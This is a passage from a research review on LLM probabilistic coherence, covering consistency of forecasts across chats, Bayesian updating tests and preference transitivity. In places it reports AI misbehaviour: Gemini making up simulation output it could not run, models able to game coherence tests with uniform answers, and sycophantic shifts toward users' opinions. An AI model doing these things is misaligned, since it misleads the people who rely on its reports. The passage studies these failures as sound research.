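| Gemini 2.5 Pro | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% | 0.115 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 in 2026: 80% | It closes below $140: 90% | 0.05 |
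| Gemma 4 31B | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by September 2026: 15% | It does not: 80% | 0.025 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Nvidia's share price closes below $140 in 2026: 30% | It closes below $130: 60% | 0.15 |

When the questions came in separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. Qwen, an older model without a reasoning mode, also improved a lot.

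The violation rate for separate chats is less serious than it looks, because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small. Answers of 50% and 51% for opposite outcomes would count as a violation, just as 50% and 90% would. The scenarios about narrower and broader events each had six thresholds, and one answer out of order was enough to fail. They also allowed some randomness in the models' answers, so some violations may be noise. A few of the supposedly identical questions differed in meaning. One question was whether federal courts would "block" certain restrictions on mail-in ballots, and its counterpart was whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% were reasonable. Still, neither noise nor wording can explain why Gemini's two answers about Taiwan add up to 123%.

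In a single chat, a model can answer the second question just by subtracting its first answer, 50%, from 100%. If the questions came in the opposite order, Gemini might give a non-Democrat 55% and then a Democrat 45%. Each chat would be coherent, but the Democrat's chances would be 50% in one and 45% in the other. Success within one chat therefore shows that a model can apply the rule to its earlier answer, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has a settled estimate.

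Asking questions together doesn't help every kind of model. Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, and its average error on negation pairs stayed at 6.4 points. Jev may still answer each question independently, but TypeSafe hasn't published how it works.

### Are separate chats one agent?

A Dutch book requires one agent who accepts all the bets. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the probability axioms alone don't require the answers to agree. Two people can disagree about an election without either being irrational, and perhaps two chats can too. Filbry and colleagues similarly attribute their own results to the lack of a persistent representation shared between chats.

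The comparison with two people is weak, though. People who disagree usually have different information or experience, whereas Andrews and Sarkar's sessions used the same model, instructions and data. The model nearly always gave the same answer to the same question, so the incompatibility between its answers to different questions wasn't random and would presumably recur if the questions were asked again.

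Separate chats with a model are more like branches of a betting company. If one branch sells a bet for less than another pays for it, customers can make a sure profit at the company's expense, even if each branch's own prices are coherent. Similarly, if one department of a firm asks a model whether a supplier will fail and another asks whether it will survive, the departments may end up with incompatible plans. It therefore makes sense to treat the chats as one agent when judging forecasts that people will rely on, though a single chat is a fairer test of whether a model can reason coherently when given all the questions together.

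### Training models to be coherent

Ordinary training on text may be one source of the problem. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a simple proof. Suppose half of all writers assert a claim and half deny it, but 80% of formal writers assert it and only 20% of informal writers do. A model that predicted text perfectly would give the claim a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. Each answer correctly predicts what such a writer would say, but the person asking wants to know whether the claim is true, and the style of the question has no bearing on that. A larger model trained in the same way would reproduce the gap more faithfully.

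The simplest remedy is to correct the answers afterward. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and adjusted the answers until they were consistent with one another. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

Dragonevskiy instead trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could extract. In the first experiment, about half of the runs ended badly. Some models learned to answer 50% to everything, and others became consistently certain without regard to the truth. Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly fixed this:

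| Training | Median profit on negation pairs | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 83.2% |
| Facts, Brier penalty and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 84.8% |

The Brier penalty alone reduced the profit to 0.118, so the betting penalty accounted for most of the remaining reduction. The method was less dependable on a model with 7 billion parameters. Negation errors disappeared, but in one of four runs, accuracy on yes-or-no facts fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

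Dragonevskiy also found that the original 7-billion-parameter model had scored well on most coherence checks partly because it was nearly certain about almost everything, like the earlier forecaster who was sure of snow in Singapore. Li and colleagues describe how a model could also game such a test by being as uncertain as possible. With three possible labels, it could assign a probability of one-third to each label and two-thirds to each pair of labels. These answers would satisfy every rule but give the user no information. Training a model for coherence therefore requires rewarding accuracy as well.

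Rewarding accuracy alone may make a model more coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced violations on Paleka's checks, although the training didn't target consistency. Andrews and Sarkar suggest also rewarding models for sets of answers that fit together, since GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it could consider all 14 events at once.

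### Have people taken the same test?

No one seems to have published the arbitrage profit for superforecasters, physicians or other experts on questions like these, so there is no direct way to tell whether models have surpassed these experts.

The closest comparison is with the general public. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) used data from a study in which Americans forecast which states Joe Biden and Donald Trump would win in 2020. GPT-5 was given the same task 553 times, each with the age, sex, education and region of one participant. The people broke several rules, and sometimes rated a combination of two results as more probable than *both* results separately. GPT-5 never did that, though it sometimes rated a combination above one of them. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly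 100%. Its training data cover the 2020 election, which may have made the task easier.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds a smaller difference in the same direction. When models and people put numbers on pairs of words such as "likely" and "unlikely", the models' numbers came closer to adding up to 100.

For experts, only a rough calculation is possible. In the 1998 study of general practitioners mentioned earlier, 38% of repeated estimates were more than 10 percentage points apart, and 13% were more than 20 apart. Giving two different probabilities for the same event guarantees a bettor a profit of half the difference, so the average profit from betting against the doctors must have been at least 0.025. That is about 12 times the average for GPT-OSS-120B, even though the model faced 14 linked questions instead of two identical ones. However, the model could count from a table of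 numbers, while the doctors had to judge heart failure from a description. Gemini's answers about Taiwan are as far apart as the doctors' least consistent repeated estimates.

Researchers could build a better human baseline from existing data. Each participant in the election study gave 78 probabilities about three states, which have only eight possible combinations of winners. Running the same linear program on those answers, excluding the conditional ones, would give an arbitrage profit for each person. Superforecasters would first need to answer a similar set of questions, and the main obstacle is the cost of their time.

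## Do models revise beliefs as Bayes' rule requires?

Recent models apply Bayes' rule almost perfectly when the prompt contains all the numbers and they can reason before answering. They are less reliable when they have to supply the numbers themselves, and much worse when they have to answer without reasoning first. When models can reason first, they clearly beat people at the calculation, but hardly anyone has compared them with experts on the rest of the task, such as supplying the numbers.

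### Two ways to test an update

The earlier disease problem gives the base rate and the test's error rates, so there is one right posterior, about 9%. A problem that supplies such numbers checks whether a model can do the calculation.

Nobody knows the correct probabilities for most real questions, but a tester can still run a coherence test, which checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a company a 30% chance of missing a debt payment. It also estimates that the finance chief would resign suddenly in 40% of cases where the company is about to miss a payment and in 10% of other cases. By Bayes' rule, a sudden resignation should raise the probability of a missed payment to (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 63%. If the model gives 85% when asked directly for that probability, its estimates are inconsistent by 22 percentage points,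 whether or not the company misses the payment.

Economists often describe faulty updates with a formula named after David Grether:

Odds after the evidence = (likelihood ratio)^β × (odds before the evidence)^α

Bayes' rule sets both α and β to 1. In the disease problem, the odds before the test are 1:99 and the likelihood ratio is 10, so the probability of disease after the test is 9%. Someone with an α of 0.5 underweights the base rate and arrives at 50%, while someone with a β of 0.5 underweights the test and arrives at 3%.

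Researchers often measure the distance between the right posterior P and the model's posterior Q with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(h) × ln(P(h) / Q(h))

The sum runs over all hypotheses h, and the result is zero only if the two posteriors are identical. In one problem with two live hypotheses, the right posterior was 96.7% and 3.3%, but Google's Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave 64.3% and 35.7%. The divergence is:

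0.967 × ln(0.967 / 0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033 / 0.357) = 0.395 − 0.079 = 0.316

Swapping P and Q would give 0.588, so the order matters. With the right posterior first, the measure heavily penalizes a model for ruling out something that is still possible. A model that gave the 3.3% hypothesis zero probability would have an infinite divergence. To avoid this, Filbry and colleagues, who set the problem, raise any probability below one in a million to that value. A model that was completely certain of the leading hypothesis would then score 0.311, about the same as Gemma, although the two mistakes are very different.

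### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

Filbry and colleagues ran both kinds of test. Their self-consistency test is the game Twenty Questions, in which a model identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model keeps a changing list of candidates and repeatedly rates how well each one fits all the answers so far. The researchers compare these ratings with what Bayes' rule implies from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer is for each animal, whether or not those estimates are accurate. For example, if the model estimates that "yes" to "Does it swim?" is 95% likely for an otter and 19% likely for a cat, a "yes" should multiply the odds of an otter over a cat by five.

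In ProteinWorld, their test with given numbers, the prompt states the prior and every relevant probability distribution. Each invented world has eight proteins with eight hidden attributes, and six experiments that reveal something about them. The names are made up so that models can't rely on memory. The Gemma example above comes from a smaller world with four proteins, all equally likely at the start. An experiment measured an attribute at −1.47, which was 29 times as likely for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. Xylocorein's posterior was therefore 29/30, or 96.7%.

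The researchers ran each test 40 times. To measure how well each model updated, separately from how well it chose evidence, they calculated the correct posterior for the evidence it had collected. They also ran a Bayesian agent that chose its own questions or experiments, and compared the final probability it gave the right answer with the model's.

Without reasoning, all five models tested fell at least 30 percentage points short of the Bayesian agent in both environments. Part of that gap arose because the models chose worse questions, so the gap overstates their errors in updating. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

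Reasoning greatly improved the results of the three models that supported it. On the simple version of ProteinWorld, their divergence was close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian agent. In Twenty Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. The remaining mistakes in ProteinWorld came from arithmetic errors or running out of space to finish, not from misunderstanding Bayes' rule. The models also wasted thousands of words rechecking correct answers.

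In the hard version, the posterior has no exact formula because of how the attributes depend on one another. The practical method is to simulate many random proteins and count how often each kind produces the observed results. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a small problem of this type under three conditions. The divergences in the last row are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Protein | Right posterior | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
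|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |
| KL divergence | 0 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.001 |

With reasoning only, Gemini identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, so it made up the output. When told not to simulate, it used rough approximations and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance. When it could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and it matched the Bayesian agent over the full set of runs.

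These results are strong evidence that models can do the calculation, especially since Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model. But scientists rarely get a complete list of hypotheses with exact probabilities for every result. They have to estimate the probabilities, and so would a model working on a real problem.

### When the model's own numbers are wrong

*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to take evidence into account. It measured how far each method deviated from a Bayesian update, a quantity called the information processing gap. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation did.

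Requiring a model to apply Bayes' rule to its own probability estimates can make it more coherent but less accurate when those estimates are wrong. Suppose a model is given the disease problem without the numbers and estimates the false positive rate at 1% when it is really 9%. With the correct base rate and sensitivity, that estimate implies a posterior of 48%. If the model instead says 15%, it fails the self-consistency test by 33 points but is much closer to the truth.

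Poor starting estimates seem to be a common problem. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw more flips of a biased coin, and that their errors came mainly from bad priors. Similarly, the physicians' starting estimates were often worse than their updates.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used less artificial evidence, from criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. Models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 played the court and estimated the probability of guilt as testimony arrived in three batches. The larger models' estimates correlated moderately with a Bayesian calculation, but that calculation relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was, so part of the mismatch may just be disagreement about the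 evidence. The larger models could also follow instructions to update in a biased way, including by Grether's formula, so how a model updates depends partly on its prompt.

A Bayesian also can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. In the disease problem, there is a 9.8% chance of a positive test, which would raise the probability of illness to 9.2%, and a 90.2% chance of a negative one, which would lower it to 0.1%. The two posteriors, weighted by those chances, average 1%, the same as the prior. *From Drift to Coherence* reports that models break this rule when they repeatedly answer a multiple-choice question with their own earlier answers in view. Their probabilities drift at first and then settle.

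### Does updating improve with scale?

Whether models revise beliefs as Bayes' rule requires depends on the measure. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between a model's changes in log odds and the changes Bayes' rule implies. By this measure, larger and more capable models from five families updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. But the paper's project page reports that the trend reverses under a measure of error.

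Both trends could be real, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the updates. Suppose Bayes' rule calls for changes of 1, 2 and 3 in log odds. A model that makes changes of 4, 8 and 12 has a perfect correlation, but its average error is 6, three times that of a model that ignores the evidence. Larger models may be better at telling strong evidence from weak but still overreact to both. All the models in this study were trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, so neither trend is much evidence about current products.

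*BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger ones were better at accumulating evidence about a hidden pattern, and their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior, but they didn't reliably make better predictions as a result. A trend line based on model size would forecast this skill poorly, because scale alone gives uneven results and reasoning has a large effect.

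### Long games

Models that answer without reasoning also update their beliefs less well as a game goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-player games, a form of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor. In some of the two-player games, the model had to work out which of two types of opponent it was facing. If one type plays action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or 14.

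The researchers measured beliefs by asking the model and by training a probe, a simple statistical model, to read the hidden fact from the network's internal activity. The internal beliefs were usually more accurate than the stated ones, and in early rounds they followed Bayes' rule much more closely. But their coherence coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-player games and by turn 3 of the more complex ones. In the two-player games, Llama's updates were about the right size at first and then became too small.

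One possible reason is that the models track how often the opponent has played A. A single action changes that frequency a lot in round 2 but very little in round 14, whereas its effect on the log odds should be the same in both rounds. The models also had to choose actions without writing out any reasoning, so this result is more comparable to the poor ProteinWorld scores without reasoning than to the good scores with it.

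In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama 3.1 70B also gave too little weight to opponents' betting in two-player poker. Its beliefs about their hands were closer to what the cards alone implied than to a posterior that took the betting into account, although the difference was small.

### Pressure from the user

A model might also change its probabilities to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. This is hard to distinguish from good reasoning because another person's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared a model's posterior when the prompt contained no opinion, when a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and when the user believed it. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behavior was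 acceptable in a given culture.

The table converts some of their average shifts in log odds into probabilities, for a model that would otherwise say 50%.

| Model | Someone else believes it | The user believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained to be consistent | 66% | 68% |

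The two small Llama models were very sycophantic. GPT-4o mini shifted more than Claude Haiku 4.5, but most of its shift occurred regardless of who held the opinion. Even the extra shift when the user held it isn't necessarily irrational, because a user who asks about a conversation may know the people in it.

Atwell and colleagues also ran the self-consistency test. Without any opinion in the prompt, a model's stated posterior typically differed from the one Bayes' rule gives for its own numbers by 20 points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed these overall errors by only a few points. It usually increased the error when the model had updated too much and reduced it when the model had updated too little. The error calculation doesn't include the opinion as evidence, so even a sensible response to it would count as a mistake.

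Training Llama 3.2 1B on its most consistent answers made it treat users' opinions and other people's almost alike. But this was partly because it became much more responsive to other people's opinions, which it had previously ignored.

### Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026) tested updating without asking for any probabilities in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer from these choices how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. There are 624 possible users, few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to calculate the exact probability of each one after every round.

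The researchers trained some models on conversations with an assistant that always picked the right flight, and others on conversations with the Bayesian Assistant, which often picked the wrong one in early rounds. They then measured how often each assistant picked the right flight from new sets of three.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
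| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian's answers | 57% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Training models on the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses worked better than training them on right answers, probably because the guesses depend only on the evidence so far, and a model can learn how the evidence leads to each guess. An assistant that always knows the right flight makes choices that nobody could infer from that evidence.

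Training Gemma only on flights also raised its accuracy on other tasks, from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. When the users were real people, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences, the trained models did better than the Bayesian Assistant. The Bayesian Assistant treated every choice as an accurate sign of the user's preferences, so it could make large errors when someone chose carelessly.

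All these models are old, and none is a modern reasoning model. Asking the original models to reason step by step didn't help much. The experiment shows that developers can train this skill directly, so it could improve suddenly if they choose to.

### Models against people

When a problem supplies the numbers, models that reason do much better than people. Gemma 4 31B can combine several measurements into an almost exact posterior over eight proteins, whereas most superforecasters got the mammogram problem wrong and the median practitioner answered 95% instead of 2% on a simpler one. The KL divergence of that 95% answer from the correct one is about 2.8 nats. Nobody seems to have tested experts on ProteinWorld, but the gap is so large that a direct comparison would hardly change the conclusion, unless the experts could also use a computer.

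In the flight task, ordinary human participants did better than the small untrained models and slightly worse than the larger ones. The participants improved by eight points over the five rounds, more than most of the models did. They assisted only 48 of the 624 simulated users.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) offers the best comparison of self-consistency in people and models. It repeats a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues. The "hypocrisy" is that both people and models criticize someone else for drawing the kind of inference they have just drawn themselves. Participants learn that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They estimate the chance that the man is the doctor, learn that one of the two recently performed surgery, and estimate again. They also estimate what percentages of doctors and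 nurses perform surgery. Vitali and Banaji compared 294 people from the original study with 420 responses each from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Both models came about as close as people did to the posteriors that their own numbers implied. But the test was easy for the models because, in at least 99% of trials, they said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, which makes it certain that the person who operated is the doctor. The prior then doesn't affect the answer, so the test reveals little about whether the models use it properly. People allowed for a few nurses who perform surgery, so their calculation was slightly harder.

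The order of the questions also affected the models more than it affected people. When Claude estimated the percentages first, it always gave a posterior of 100%, but when it estimated them last, its median posterior was 95%. In a similar scenario about pilots and flight attendants, the order changed the models' answers but not those of the 348 human participants.

People still did better in at least one game, the number game, in which players see numbers that follow a hidden rule and judge which other numbers would fit. A Bayesian player considers every possible rule and weights each by its posterior probability. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) found that people's answers fitted this description better than those of a GPT model, which relied more on the single rule that best explained the examples. As a result, the model was worse at generalizing from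 one example.

*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) separates choosing what evidence to collect from drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning improved models' conclusions greatly but their choice of evidence only slightly. A model could therefore surpass people at updating beliefs and still learn more slowly, because it collects less useful evidence.

Only one of these direct comparisons includes experts. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared AI with clinicians on estimating the probability of disease before and after a test result. The AI dates from 2023, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. To compare updating alone, researchers would have to examine the likelihood ratios implied by each participant's estimates, as in the earlier survey of practitioners,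 as well as the final probabilities.

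## Are models' preferences consistent?

Models' preferences rarely form cycles when the options are simple, such as investments described by two numbers. They are much less consistent on moral questions and other matters of value. More capable models do better on some tests, but the trend has clear exceptions, and letting a model reason before it chooses may help more than making it larger. None of the main studies tested human experts alongside the models.

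### Measuring transitivity

The simplest measure is the cycle rate. A tester takes three options, has a model choose between each pair, and checks whether the choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The cycle rate is the share of triples that produce a cycle. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would have a cycle rate of 25%.

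Because a model may choose differently when it sees the same pair again, researchers also test the probabilities of its choices. The two standard conditions apply whenever the model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time:

Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A over C) ≥ 1/2

Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

Suppose a model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. It meets the weak condition because its majority choices fit the ranking A-B-C. To meet the strong condition, it would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because if A is better than B, A should be further ahead of C than B is. The model falls short of that by 20 percentage points.

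If this model chose once from each pair, the chance of a cycle would be 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 26%. Raising P(A over C) to 90% would satisfy the strong condition, but the chance of a cycle would still be 11%. So a cycle rate based on single choices includes some cycles caused only by randomness.

Failing the strong condition isn't necessarily irrational. Suppose a traveler can't decide between Paris and Rome and picks each half the time. The traveler would always take Paris plus $1 over Paris alone, but the extra dollar would barely affect the choice between Paris and Rome. The strong condition would require the traveler to choose Paris plus $1 over Rome every time. Violations of the weak condition are more worrying, but they can also come from a mixture of orderly rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues tested for such a mixture in human choices using a limit of 1. In the first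 example the total is 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.9, which is within that limit.

### Do cycles become rarer as models improve?

The idea that more capable models have more consistent preferences comes mainly from *Utility Engineering*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2025. They asked models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. A utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes, described the choices well. More capable models also had more coherent and stronger preferences. But the outcomes were hypothetical, so the models' choices had no consequences.

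In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The 200 questions, most of them from the website Quora, fell into ten categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. Another experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens (word fragments) to save money, but the models weren't told about the cutoff before they chose.

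More capable models had preference cycles less often. The correlation between the logarithm of a model's cycle rate and its score on Artificial Analysis's general index was −0.67. With other capability measures or the model's release date in place of the index, the correlation was between −0.64 and −0.82.

Part of this trend may come from greater decisiveness. Each model seems to have chosen between each pair only once, so chance affects its cycle rate. Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had stronger preferences (r = 0.51), with choices further from 50-50. Stronger preferences produce fewer chance cycles even if the underlying ranking stays the same.

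### Position bias

A more serious problem is position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the two options. If a model always picked the first one, its choices would depend entirely on the shuffling, and its cycle rate would be about 25%, the same as for coin tosses.

The estimates imply that some models choose between equally attractive work tasks almost entirely by the order in which the tasks appear. Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first task 99.6% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pick the second about 98% of the time.

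The researchers repeated the analysis without the strongly biased models, which would favor one position at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive. This left 14 models for the questions. The correlation weakened to −0.60 but was still significant, while the rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant (p = 0.13). For the work tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was only −0.25 (p = 0.42). With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so a trend on the work tasks could still be as strong as the one on the questions, but these data don't show it.

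All six models removed from the question analysis ran without reasoning, as did six of the seven removed from the work-task analysis. On average, models that reasoned had less than half as much position bias on the questions as models that didn't, and about a quarter as much on the work tasks. They also tended to score higher on the capability index, so some of the apparent effect of capability may be due to reasoning.

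Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because cyclic preferences are incoherent whatever causes them. Their reasoning is fair from a user's point of view, since anyone who controls the order of the options can control the choice of a model with position bias. But a model that chooses by position isn't expressing a preference between the tasks, so a fall in position bias is weak evidence that models' values are becoming better ordered.

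### More than one ranking

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the strong condition on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They also chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine project. Each dataset had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

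Random variation alone will produce some violations, so the researchers estimated how large the violations would be if each model had a single ranking plus independent noise. The actual violations were larger in every combination of model and dataset they report, even when they kept the wording and order fixed. The average excess was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

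Some violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when choosing between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several orderly rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. They note that models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five rankings predicted choices it hadn't seen at least as well as one with a single ranking.

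Different values can't fully explain the multiple rankings, because they also appeared on factual questions. Denver is the 19th largest US city. It seemed to be third in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the model's dominant ranking. The model's answers apparently reflected incompatible beliefs about Denver's size.

A mixture of rankings doesn't explain every violation either. A single ranking best described Gemma 4 31B's choices on the Moral Machine dilemmas, yet those choices still broke the strong condition. This can happen when some comparisons are easier than others, as the Paris example shows. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from noise correlated across comparisons.

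### A larger model with less consistent values

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making seven versions including the original. They then had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A itself, it should also prefer the improved version to B. So improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it over the same statement.

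The table shows how often this held across all seven rungs.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both columns. When it compared two rungs directly, it picked the better one about 99% of the time, so its worse results didn't come from misordering the rungs. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make values more coherent, but they haven't tested this.

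Reasoning made a larger difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family. Nano, the smallest model, scored higher with reasoning than GPT-5.4 did without it. Reasoning helped five of the six models in the table, but GLM-4.5 got worse. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) likewise found that models complied more with four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, when they could think before answering.

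On the ladder score, a single reversed choice out of 20 can make a model fail, but a model can pass while ignoring the rungs. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes because its rate of choosing them never falls. A model that always takes the first option also passes, because each version appears in both orders and so gets chosen exactly half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but showed a clear upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. That could be sensible if one statement matters far more than the other, but it makes the high score less impressive.

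This weakness doesn't explain GPT-5.4's result, since GPT-5.4 Mini also showed a clear upward trend more often than GPT-5.4 did. The result is therefore a real exception to the idea that consistency rises with capability, though it comes from one family of models.

The scores also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the comparisons for ladders about life and species but only 39% for ladders about personal freedom.

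### Why averaging makes choices look orderly

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety. The wrongs came in six sets, ranging from most to least severe, and the models saw each set in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the models, so they had to switch reasoning off.

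The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. Coin tosses on the 21 pairs of seven options would produce a perfect ranking in only about one set in 400, so the models' choices had a good deal of structure. But when the researchers required the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, only eight sets fitted one, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases.

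Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture of rankings could produce the probabilities exactly, and only 13 of the 60 sets passed. This is compatible with the result of Chawla and colleagues, who asked whether a mixture predicts choices better than one ranking does. A mixture can be the better approximation without fitting exactly.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair. The averages for four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages passed the mixture test, although the model had failed it on every individual set. All four ranked physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people did in an earlier experiment. But the averaged rankings didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

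Averaging can do this because inconsistencies in different directions cancel out:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 30% | Cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second set | 30% | 30% | 90% | Cycle: B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | Ranking: A, B, C |

Both sets are cyclic, and neither fits a mixture of rankings. Their average fits both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and it also meets the strong condition. But the model did not follow the ranking A-B-C in either set.

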